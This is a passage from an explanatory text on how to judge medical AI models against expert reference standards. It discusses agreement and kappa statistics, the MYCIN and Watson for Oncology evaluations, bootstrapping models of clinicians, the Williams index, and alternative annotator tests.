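The highest agreement that a model can reach with Dr A rises with the model's accuracy until the model is as accurate as Dr A, then falls as its accuracy increases further. This hardly mattered when models were much worse than clinicians, because most disagreements were the model's mistakes. Some models now outscore individual clinicians on cases with known answers, so a larger share of the disagreements may be the clinician's mistakes, but a single-expert standard counts every disagreement against the model.

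### Four scenarios for agreement

Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, object to agreement figures on related grounds. Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended cancer treatments, and its maker, IBM, promoted it by how often it agreed with doctors. They describe four hypothetical scenarios:

- The program and the oncologists agree, and both choose the best available treatment. The program only confirms what the oncologists already knew.
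- They agree, but both choose a worse treatment. The agreement gives the oncologists false reassurance and leads the developers to think that the program is right.
- They disagree, and the program's choice is better. Patients would benefit if the oncologists followed it, but they need some way to tell that it is better.
- They disagree, and the oncologists' choice is better. Following the program would harm patients.

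They conclude that agreement is weak evidence about the outcomes of the treatments chosen. The scenarios do show that agreement can be high even when the treatment is bad. But how strong the evidence is depends on how often each scenario occurs. Suppose there are two treatments, and the oncologists pick the better one for 80% of patients. One program also picks the better one 80% of the time, but its errors are independent of theirs. Another program copies the oncologists.

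| Scenario | Program with independent errors | Program that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both choose the better treatment | 64% | 80% |
| Agree, both choose the worse one | 4% | 20% |
| Disagree, program is right | 16% | 0% |
| Disagree, oncologists are right | 16% | 0% |

The program with independent errors agrees with the oncologists for 68% of patients. When they agree, the shared choice is right 94% of the time (64 of every 68 cases), compared with 80% for either alone, so agreement is good evidence that the choice is right. The copying program agrees with the oncologists for every patient, and the shared choice is right 80% of the time, the same as for the oncologists alone, so its agreement adds no evidence.

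So Tupasela and Di Nucci's claim is correct for a program that copies and too strong for one that reaches its answers independently. The evidence also depends on the oncologists being good. If they chose no better than a coin toss, agreement with them would leave the independent program's chance of being right at 80%. If they were right for only 30% of patients, agreement would lower it to 63%. With more than two treatments, independent agreement usually counts for more, because two independent mistakes are less likely to land on the same wrong treatment. (There are then also scenarios that the four leave out, such as a disagreement between two equally good treatments.)

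When an expert has been shown to be accurate on a set of cases, a model's agreement with her is evidence that it is accurate on those cases too, and the reason for the agreement hardly matters. If Dr A is right on 98% of a representative set of cases and the model agrees with her on 97% of them, the model must be right on at least 95%, even if it only copies her. If she were right on 80%, the same level of agreement would guarantee only 77%.

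### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

The supplier's figures show that its model shares some of Dr A's mistakes. She was wrong in 20 of the 100 cases, and the model disagreed with her in only ten. Even if all ten disagreements were in cases she got wrong, the model must have repeated her mistakes in the other ten. Whenever a model agrees with an expert more often than the expert is right, it has repeated some of the expert's errors.

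Making the same mistakes as the expert doesn't prove that the model copied her. Both may have learned from the same textbooks, or the vignettes may have pointed most readers towards the wrong answer. Doctors make the same mistakes as one another for the same reasons.

Kurvers and colleagues derive what agreement would look like if the errors were independent. For yes-or-no questions, the expected agreement between the model and Dr A is

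$$g = ma + (1-m)(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.80$, this gives 0.62 for a model that is right 70% of the time, 0.74 for one that is right 90% of the time and 0.80 for a flawless one. Here agreement rises with the model's accuracy but can't exceed Dr A's own. We can therefore reply to the sceptic that, as long as the expert is right more than half the time, the more accurate of two models with independent errors will tend to agree with her more.

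How much a model's accuracy raises its agreement with an expert depends on how accurate the expert is. If one model is ten percentage points more accurate than another, its expected agreement is higher by ten points times $2a-1$, where $a$ is the expert's accuracy. The difference is six points with Dr A and one point with an expert who is right 55% of the time. A one-point difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation in a 100-case test.

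The ranking fails when one of the models imitates the expert, because a copy of Dr A agrees with her more often than the flawless model does. Agreement with her is therefore more useful for comparing models that had no access to her decisions than for judging one that the supplier trained on them. Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on people, whose decisions were only moderately correlated. They measured each person's average agreement with all the others instead of with a single benchmark.

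The most direct check is the model's performance on the cases Dr A got wrong. If the model gets most of them right, it has some competence that did not come from her. If it matches her wrong answers as often as her right ones, the agreement reflects imitation or a shared source of error.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists have studied imitations of individual clinicians since at least 1960, when Paul Hoffman proposed describing a clinician's judgments as a weighted sum of the facts available to her. He called this description "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the judgments without necessarily showing how the clinician thinks.

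Goldberg built a formula of this kind for each of his 29 psychologists. He used regression to find the weights on the 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

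An identity called the lens model equation explains how this is possible. It separates a judge's success into parts:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the available facts predicts the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge, and it serves as a measure of her consistency.
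- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights work.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It captures any valid judgment that a weighted sum misses, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

The formula applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency and uses nothing else, so its correlation with the truth is $G R_e$. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08, which gives the formula a correlation of 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The psychologist loses about 0.07 of that through inconsistency and regains about 0.05 through judgment that the formula doesn't capture, so the formula's correlation is slightly higher than the psychologist's.

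These formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did, partly because they did not fully match the psychologists' judgments. A formula that also reproduced the mistakes a psychologist made when tired would have agreed with him more and predicted the diagnoses less well.

Dawes doubted that such formulas had captured much individual expertise. He and Bernard Corrigan replaced the psychologists' weights with random ones, fixing only whether each score counted for or against psychosis. The random formulas correlated with the diagnoses at 0.30 on average, almost the same as the formulas built from the psychologists, and equal weights did better than either at 0.34. In three studies on predicting students' performance, random weights did at least as well as weights taken from the judges. Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction,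 but much worse at combining them. If so, a successful imitation of Dr A may reflect common medical knowledge more than anything distinctive about her.

The size of the benefit in medicine is also uncertain, because the estimate depends heavily on statistical corrections. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. On average, the formulas' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the judges', but the advantage was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts. In medicine it was zero. Correcting for measurement error and other statistical distortions raised the estimate for a subset of ten medical tasks from 0.01 to 0.35.

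Consistency also doesn't help when the judge's policy is bad. In the Hodgkin's study, which Kaufmann and Wittmann include, formulas imitating the pathologists' overall ratings did no better than the pathologists. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what some piece of information means, a model of their decisions will reproduce it.

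### From formulas to language models

A language model that learns from an expert's decisions can also avoid her occasional mistakes, depending on how it produces its answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model which reproduces its experts' answers in the same proportions can't beat the best of them if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. Such a model repeats an expert's random mistakes as often as she makes them.

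The result changes at low "temperature", a setting that makes the model give its most probable answers more often. If the expert's mistakes are random, her most common answer is still the right one, so a model that always gives her most common answer will be right more often than she is.

In the earlier example, Dr A gives her usual answer 89% of the time. Suppose that answer is right for 80 of 100 cases. Allowing for her lapses, she is right about 73% of the time (0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.11). A model that always gave her usual answer would avoid those lapses and be right 80% of the time. But it would also repeat her misconceptions, so it would always be wrong on the other 20 cases, where she is occasionally right by accident.

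Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained three small models on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At very low temperature, the first two models played at a level of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its training data, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in that data. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it would improve a model of Dr A, because medicine's rules are less clear than those of chess and its measures of skill are less reliable.

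A more basic difference from Goldberg's formulas is that most language models learn from enormous numbers of people. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with simulated experts who wrote about a set of invented facts. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right but they all made different mistakes, a model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the right answer was usually the most common one. Real people often share misconceptions, as the researchers point out, so the most common answer can be wrong.

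They describe two other ways to surpass the experts. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn cardiology chiefly from cardiologists and dermatology chiefly from dermatologists. It may also combine facts that no single person had put together. A formula built from one psychologist's ratings can do neither. Surpassing Dr A in these ways would not make a model resemble her, because the model would disagree with her wherever its wider knowledge led to a better decision.

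The research on judges therefore applies in part to language models. It shows that an imitation can be better than the original, and that imitation alone won't correct a misconception. Goldberg's *advantage of the formula* does not automatically apply. His formulas used 11 scores that people had already chosen and coded, and they always gave the same answer to the same scores. A language model reads free text, may give weight to irrelevant wording, and can give different answers to the same case. Developers also usually train the model further after it has learned from human writing, a step that Zhang and colleagues' theory leaves out.

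### Cases that nobody tested

Agreement on one set of cases suggests agreement on others from the same source, and Goldberg's formulas held up well on new cases. Formulas built from half of the profiles beat their psychologists on the other half in 86% of comparisons. Those built from a tenth did so on the remaining profiles in 72%.

Agreement with an expert at one hospital may not carry over to another. In one of Goldberg's seven samples, the typical formula's correlation with the diagnoses was 0.10 higher than the psychologist's, while in another it was 0.07 lower. Nobody can work out what a language model will do with a new patient the way they can work out a formula's result from its weights, so agreement on middle-aged smokers gives little assurance about a pregnant woman with the same pain. The FDA recommends that studies include the full range of disease, patients with other relevant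 conditions and different demographic groups.

Agreement can change even if neither the model nor the expert does. In a variation on its 220-patient example, FDA quadruples the number of patients without the condition and assumes both methods behave as before. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%. But agreement on the patients whom the comparison method calls positive falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, because more of them are now false positives that the new test calls negative. A supplier could raise its model's overall agreement by testing it in a clinic where fewer patients have the condition.

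### When the disagreements are the dangerous cases

An agreement rate counts every case equally, but some wrong decisions do far more harm than others. Suppose 5% of the patients in a chest-pain clinic have a dangerous condition, and Dr A recognises all of them and sends everyone else home. A model that sent everyone home would agree with her 95% of the time but miss every patient who needed help. A model that kept in all the dangerous cases, plus another 5% of the clinic's patients who could safely have gone home, would have the same agreement rate, but its mistakes would waste some beds rather than leave dangerous conditions untreated.

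Kappa exposes the model that sends everyone home, but it can miss the same problem in a less extreme form. FDA gives an example with 572 patients in which two tests each agree with a comparison method for 552. If "positive" means "admit" and Dr A takes the place of the comparison method, the results are:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Both admit | 40 | 40 |
| Test sends home, Dr A admits | 19 | 1 |
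| Test admits, Dr A sends home | 1 | 19 |
| Both send home | 512 | 512 |
| Overall agreement | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Agreement on patients Dr A admits | 67.8% | 97.6% |

Kappa is about 0.78 for both tests because it counts the two kinds of disagreement equally. If Dr A is right about these patients, almost a third of those who need to be admitted are sent home in test A, and one such patient is sent home in test B.

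Dangerous conditions are often rare, so a random sample may contain too few cases to be informative. In the clinic above, 100 patients would include about five. Even if the model agreed with Dr A on all 20 dangerous cases in a sample, its true rate of disagreement on them could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Researchers can deliberately include more dangerous cases, as long as they report those results separately from the results for ordinary patients.

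Researchers also need to check whether the model and the expert were right, including when they agree. FDA describes a workable design, applying the reference standard to every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If the two agreed on 95 of 100 cases, researchers might check all five disagreements and 20 of the agreements. If one of those 20 was a shared mistake, the best estimate would be about five shared mistakes among the 95.

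## How far experts disagree, and how to judge a model against that spread

For many clinical decisions, no later result will show who was right. Researchers can then judge a model only by comparing it with experts, and 75% agreement, for example, means little until they know how often the experts agree with one another. The developers of MYCIN, an early medical AI program, faced this problem in the 1970s.

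### The MYCIN evaluations

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using rules its developers had written with infectious-disease specialists. By 1973 the developers had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through it. The doctors on the team were impressed, but the developers wanted better evidence than their team's praise.

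*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project, describes what the team did next. First, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and approved of just under 75% of it. That seemed low for an expert program, but nobody knew what a human expert would have scored. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and may have been stricter with it than with a colleague.

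For a second study the developers recruited ten specialists, five of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts. The program had improved since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. The developers had wanted a majority of experts to approve of the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. They began to wonder whether anyone could score higher than 75%.

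Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the computer program MYCIN with human prescribers on the same ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. They collected ten prescriptions for each patient: one from MYCIN, eight from people at Stanford, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

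| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Treatable infections missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
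| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating of the ten prescribers. The 90% target was unrealistic, since no faculty specialist won majority approval in more than half the cases. With only ten patients, the order of the top few prescribers could easily be due to luck, but the student's low score suggests the ratings tracked expertise to some extent.

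The ratings and the missed infections are only loosely related. Faculty specialist 5 covered every treatable infection but had the lowest rating of the five, partly because covering the infection is not all that matters. The treating doctors also covered every treatable infection, but they often prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

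MYCIN prescribed penicillin for one patient with meningococcal meningitis, and four of the eight evaluators had also chosen penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. Judged against a single expert, MYCIN would have passed or failed this case depending on which of the eight was chosen. Yu and colleagues required a majority, so the tie counted as a failure.

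### What the MYCIN team made of the disagreement

MYCIN's developers argue in *The Problem of Evaluation* that patients' outcomes are a poor guide to whether a prescription was sensible. MYCIN might cover the four most likely bacteria, only for the laboratory to find a rare fifth that no expert had expected. Some patients also die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. The team therefore judged MYCIN's advice by whether the experts agreed with it, and accepted that the program and the experts would sometimes be wrong together. This is reasonable for a single patient, but bad luck evens out over hundreds of patients, and a consistently better way of prescribing should eventually show in their outcomes, though ten patients were far too few to show this.

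In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the 800 ratings from the meningitis study. On average, two evaluators agreed about whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of all prescriptions, so two people accepting that share at random would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was therefore only about 0.18. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the evaluators gave the same verdict.

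Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement. It was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so a few unusual ones did not account for it. Some evaluators were more lenient than others, but pairs with similar leniency agreed barely more often than other pairs (rank correlation 0.04). There were faint signs of two schools of thought, one with three evaluators and one with two, but a sixth evaluator agreed with both groups more than average.

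Letsinger counted how often the evaluators approved of one another's recommendations. They had rated these without knowing it, because an evaluator's own choice was usually identical to one of the ten prescriptions. They approved of one another's choices 69.9% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the prescribers' choices. Much of the disagreement had therefore been about treatments that no evaluator would have chosen. However, the evaluators could have read the ten prescriptions before writing down their own, which may have brought their choices closer together.

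### Recent measurements

Clinicians still disagree about as much on some tasks. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight doctors to sort 30 vignettes into three categories of heart risk. Three senior cardiologists set the reference standard, discussing the cases on which they had first disagreed. The eight doctors' weighted kappas against this standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the kappa for their pooled answers was 0.52. The weighting penalises a two-category error four times as heavily as a one-category error.

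The 11 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.40 and 0.69. Eight of them reached at least 0.52 in the table of results, although the number given in the text is five. Matching the average clinician is not a demanding standard here, because the average includes one whose answers agreed little with the cardiologists'. Six of the models made two-category errors, which none of the eight doctors did.

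Much of this disagreement was probably error. European guidelines set out how to calculate a patient's risk, and the three cardiologists had initially disagreed on only 3 of the 30 vignettes. When the researchers used a spreadsheet to apply the official formula to the facts each model had extracted from the vignettes, every model's kappa rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 on the vignettes to which the formula applied. When a published rule gives the answer, a doctor who departs from it without a reason has usually made a mistake.

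Surgeons can disagree widely about how to treat a dislocated shoulder. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* (Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues, 2025), six surgeons chose among five treatments for each of 40 invented patients. All six agreed on the treatment for 15% of the patients, the three specialists for 32.5% and the three residents for 35%. The six worked in the same unit, so surgeons from different hospitals might have agreed even less. On the other hand, the researchers generated most of the patients' characteristics at random, which may have produced odd combinations that made agreement less likely.

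Larger panels agree unanimously less often, so these percentages are not comparable with agreement between two people. ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model, gave the same answer in two sessions for 70% of the patients. Only two of its answers had to match, while each group of surgeons needed three, so the model was not necessarily twice as consistent as the surgeons.

*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (Toal, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys. In it, 1,181 kidney specialists from 83 countries said when they would take a tissue sample from a patient's kidney, a procedure that can cause serious bleeding. The most common answer to each question received between 31.6% and 66.5% of the votes.

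Those percentages limit how well any model can do against a single-expert standard. If researchers pick one of the specialists at random, the model's best strategy is to give the most common answer to every question. Across the 11 questions, this would match the chosen specialist 51% of the time on average. A higher score would mean the model had learned something about that doctor or had matched by chance.

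In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025), the result depends on how the researchers combine the ratings of the experts' answers. Three senior cancer specialists and a model small enough to run inside a hospital answered 50 questions from everyday radiotherapy practice. Other doctors rated the answers without being told who had written them, though they could often guess. The model's answer was at least as good as the experts' average on 54% of the questions, at least as good as the best expert answer on 38%, and better than all three experts' answers on only 4%.

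Matching the best of three answers is harder than matching any one expert, because no single expert gives the best answer every time. If four equally good people answered and there were no ties, each would come first on 25% of the questions. The model's 38% includes ties, so it is hard to tell whether it did better or worse than that. Its average rating (3.38 out of 5) was not significantly different from that of the three experts together (3.63), but one of the three did significantly better than the model, so the overall result is less impressive for a hospital that has that expert on staff.

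### Why experts disagree

Two experts might give different answers for at least four reasons besides error, and researchers need to respond to each reason differently.

Experts also disagree with themselves. In 15 of the 800 ratings in the meningitis study, an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to their own. In another 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. Together these make up 4.6% of the ratings. Some evaluators may have been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore. In *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, Ronchetti, Jud and colleagues (2019) checked for inconsistency by having experts trace the same layer of the eye three times on each scan. They wanted at least 70% of an expert's points to fall within five pixels of that expert's own average. Averaging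 several answers from one expert removes much of this noise.

Experts can disagree because a vignette leaves out information and they fill the gaps with different assumptions. MYCIN's first reviewers complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a printout of the program's questions. In the meningitis study, no organisms were visible under the microscope in six of the ten cases, so the prescribers had to work from the clinical picture. The remedy is to supply the missing fact and ask the experts again. If they then agree, their disagreement came from different assumptions about the patient.

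Doctors learn habits from their teachers and hospitals, so experts from different schools of practice may disagree. Sometimes each school is right in its own region, since an antibiotic that works well in one region may fail in another where more of the bacteria are resistant. Critics of the first MYCIN study raised this point because all of its reviewers worked at Stanford. If experts from the same school agree closely with each other, researchers should report the model's agreement with each school separately, because an overall figure would depend mostly on how many experts they had recruited from each.

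**Different values.** Two doctors can agree on every risk and still weigh the harms differently. Toal and colleagues turned the kidney specialists' answers into a score from 0 to 44, where a higher score means a greater willingness to do a biopsy. The most common answers add up to 23. A medical model called MedLM gave the most common answer on 5 of the 11 questions but scored 11, lower than about 99% of the specialists. Claude 3 matched on 4 questions and scored 34, higher than 99% of them. Counting matches would make these two models look alike, although one avoids biopsies and the other recommends them freely. (Values are only part of the explanation for the specialists' own differences, which also varied with their country, seniority and technical skill.)

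More test results cannot settle a disagreement about values. If Dr A would keep a man with chest pain in hospital overnight and Dr B would let him go home with a 2% risk, the missing information is how the patient feels about that risk. Agreeing with either doctor does not make a model's answer right or wrong.

### When changing the expert changes the winner

Suppose Dr A and Dr B each decide whether to admit the same 100 patients with chest pain. Both would admit the same 40 and send the same 30 home. Only Dr A would admit the other 30. Two models then judge the same patients.

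| | Patients | Model X admits | Model Y admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors admit | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Only Dr A admits | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Both doctors send home | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| **Agreement with Dr A** | | **86%** | **71%** |
| **Agreement with Dr B** | | **68%** | **89%** |

With Dr A as the reference standard, model X scores 15 points higher than model Y. With Dr B, Y scores 21 points higher. On the 70 patients about whom the doctors agree, Y matches them on 65 and X on 62. On the contested cases, X matches Dr A on 18 more patients than Y does, which outweighs Y's lead of three on the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, the ranking depends on which doctor is the reference whenever the gap between the models is larger on the contested cases than on the others.

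Adding more patients would reduce sampling error, but it would not solve the problem of relying on one expert. A study with 10,000 patients and Dr A as the only expert would show very precisely which model is more like Dr A, but not whether that model also agrees more with other experts.

A model's score can change this much depending on which rater it is compared with. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI system's ratings of counselling sessions in Kenya with those of human raters. On thoroughness, the system's chance-corrected agreement was 0.63 with one rater and 0.36 with another. On a second scale it was 0.76 and 0.44. A competing system that scored 0.50 on thoroughness with both raters would have ranked below this one using the first rater and above it using the second.

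### The Williams index

When experts disagree this much, a fairer standard than agreement with all of them is that a model should differ from them no more than they differ from one another. Kokkas and colleagues applied a version of this standard by checking whether agreement within a group of experts fell when a model joined.

The Williams index expresses it as a single number. With $n$ experts, let $a(M,i)$ be the model's agreement with expert $i$, and $a(i,k)$ the agreement between experts $i$ and $k$. Then

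$$I = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(M,i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<k} a(i,k)}$$

One index divides the model's average agreement with the experts by the average agreement between two experts. An index of 1 means that the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other. Ronchetti and colleagues used this index to judge software that measures changes in the thickness of a layer at the back of the eye, where there was no true measurement to compare with.

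For example, in *Image Perceptual Similarity Metrics for the Assessment of Basal Cell Carcinoma* (2023), a study of skin-cancer images, six people and a computer system rated how similar pairs of images were in colour. The average kappa was 0.65 between two people and 0.64 between the system and a person, so the index is 0.64 / 0.65, or about 0.98.

Suppose that Dr A, Dr B and Dr C make yes-or-no decisions about a new set of 100 patients. They all agree on 60. Dr A disagrees with the other two on 20, Dr B on 12 and Dr C on 8. Dr A and Dr B therefore agree on 68 patients, Dr A and Dr C on 72, and Dr B and Dr C on 80, for an average of 73.3. A model gives the doctors' shared answer on 52 of the 60 unanimous cases. On the rest, it matches the majority in 12 of the 20 cases where Dr A dissents, 7 of Dr B's 12 and 4 of Dr C's 8. It therefore agrees with the three doctors on 71, 73 and 75 patients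 respectively, an average of 73, and its index is 0.995.

By this measure, the model could be a fourth doctor in the group. But the index is only an average, and a model that matched one doctor perfectly and another badly could get the same result. The index also needs a confidence interval, because 0.995 from 100 patients could easily have been 0.95 or 1.05 with different patients. A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the model is more skilled than the doctors. A program that always gave the majority's answer would agree with the three doctors on 80, 88 and 92 patients, for an index of 1.18, even if the majority was often wrong.

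### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the same idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. They designed it for researchers who pay people to label data ("annotators") and want to know whether a model could do the job instead. With doctors as the annotators, it works like this:

1. Leave out one doctor, say Dr A.
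2. For each patient, work out what share of the remaining doctors gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as Dr A.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as Dr A's, and how often Dr A's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model does better than Dr A, after giving it a head start to reflect the fact that models are cheaper than doctors.
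5. Repeat for every doctor, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

In symbols, let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of cases on which the model does at least as well as doctor $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which the doctor does at least as well as the model. The head start is $\varepsilon$. The model beats the doctor if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The test statistic over $n$ cases is

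$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. The more negative $t_j$ is, the stronger the evidence for the model.

With three doctors and yes-or-no answers, a simple count gives the same result. When the two remaining doctors disagree with each other, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the case is a tie. Only the cases on which they agree make a difference. For the 100 patients above, the counts are:

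| Doctor left out | Other two agree on | Doctor contradicts them | Model contradicts them | $\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 80 | 20 | 16 | −0.04 |
| Dr B | 72 | 12 | 13 | +0.01 |
| Dr C | 68 | 8 | 12 | +0.04 |

The model is slightly closer to the group than Dr A, about as close as Dr B, and slightly further away than Dr C. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the model a head start of 0.2 when the annotators are experts. For Dr A, the standard deviation is 0.448, so $t$ is (−0.04 − 0.2) / 0.0448, or about −5.4. For Dr B and Dr C, $t$ is −4.9 and −4.6. The model beats all three, so it passes easily.

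It would also pass with a head start of 0.1, beating Dr A and Dr B but not Dr C. At 0.05 it would beat nobody. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the head start the researchers choose. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed when the head start was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

The recommended minimum is three annotators, because with two there is no group to compare the model with. The t-test needs at least 30 cases. With a head start of 0.2, 50 to 100 cases are usually enough, while a head start of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. Researchers should run the test separately for each kind of judgment. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

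If there is only one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less expert people and testing whether the model matches the expert better than they do. For example, a hospital could test whether a model predicts Dr A's decisions better than her junior colleagues can. This comparison makes the result easier to interpret, but Dr A's answers remain the standard, and a supplier could make its model look good by choosing weak juniors.

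### The head start and rare dangers

The recommended head start is largest for experts because their time costs the most. That makes sense for labelling research data, where a much larger dataset may justify a few extra errors. It is harder to defend for decisions about patients. In the three-doctor example, with a head start of 0.2 and enough cases, a model could pass even if it contradicted the other two doctors on nearly 20 more patients in every 100 than the doctor it replaces. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice of head start should reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that high-stakes fields can require a model to beat more than half of the annotators.

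Rare conditions make this worse. The model in the earlier example sends everyone home from a clinic where 5% of the patients are in danger. Against three doctors who recognise every dangerous case, it loses to each of them on five patients in 100 and ties on the other 95. It still beats all three with a head start of 0.2, or even 0.1.

Similarly, in one of the experiments, human raters had given 89% of a set of text summaries the top mark for consistency, and the only model to pass on that measure also gave the top mark most of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare answers. A clinical study would need that version, or a separate analysis of the dangerous cases.

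### When different doctors see different patients

The test requires the same experts to judge all the cases, which busy clinicians may not have time to do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each case, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. The model passes if the swap can be shown to raise disagreement by less than 10%. For instance, if chance-corrected agreement among the humans is 0.60, agreement must stay reliably above 0.56 after the swap.

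In simulations where the researchers knew the right answers, a model that was more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 cases and 98% with 200. Models that were less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. The researchers then tried 18 models, including some from 2026, on 20 real datasets, mostly of everyday text and images. The models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% if each used the prompt style that suited it best.

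Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, since at very low levels even random answers can pass. Agreement among the meningitis evaluators was about 0.18, just below that threshold. The comparison is rough because they were grading other people's prescriptions, not choosing from a fixed list, but it suggests that experts in a difficult area of medicine may share little common judgment against which to measure a model.

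A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the experts. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed when Omar and colleagues required them to pass within each of 13 demographic groups. In medicine, the minority might be clinicians from one school of practice, such as the evaluators who wanted a second drug for meningococcal meningitis.

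### Fitting in and being right

If a model passes either test, it could replace one of these experts on similar cases and the group would agree about as well as before. The model's answers could still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a model that always gives the experts' majority answer gets a perfect score, even if the majority is wrong.

When the experts are mostly right, showing that a model falls within their range of disagreement is decent evidence that it is accurate. Omar and colleagues could check this on one set of photographs of everyday objects, where the correct labels were known and people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

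A model's disagreement with every expert on a panel is much weaker evidence that the model is wrong when the experts share a mistake, as some of the prescribers compared with MYCIN did. One of the ten patients had tuberculous meningitis, and five of the ten prescribers failed to treat it, including the three people with the highest ratings (two faculty specialists and the fellow). If those three had been the panel, they would have agreed that the patient did not need drugs for tuberculosis, and MYCIN, which never missed a treatable infection, would have been marked wrong on that case.

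## Reference standards built from a few named authorities

Many tests of medical AI still take their answers from a few named authorities, such as the specialists at a famous hospital or the writers of a standard textbook, on the theory that a few excellent judges are better than many ordinary ones. This works only if the test's designers can identify the excellent judges. A researcher who wanted only the best prescribers for a reference standard might well have chosen the three top-rated people in the MYCIN study, all of whom missed the case of tuberculous meningitis.

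### How researchers choose authorities

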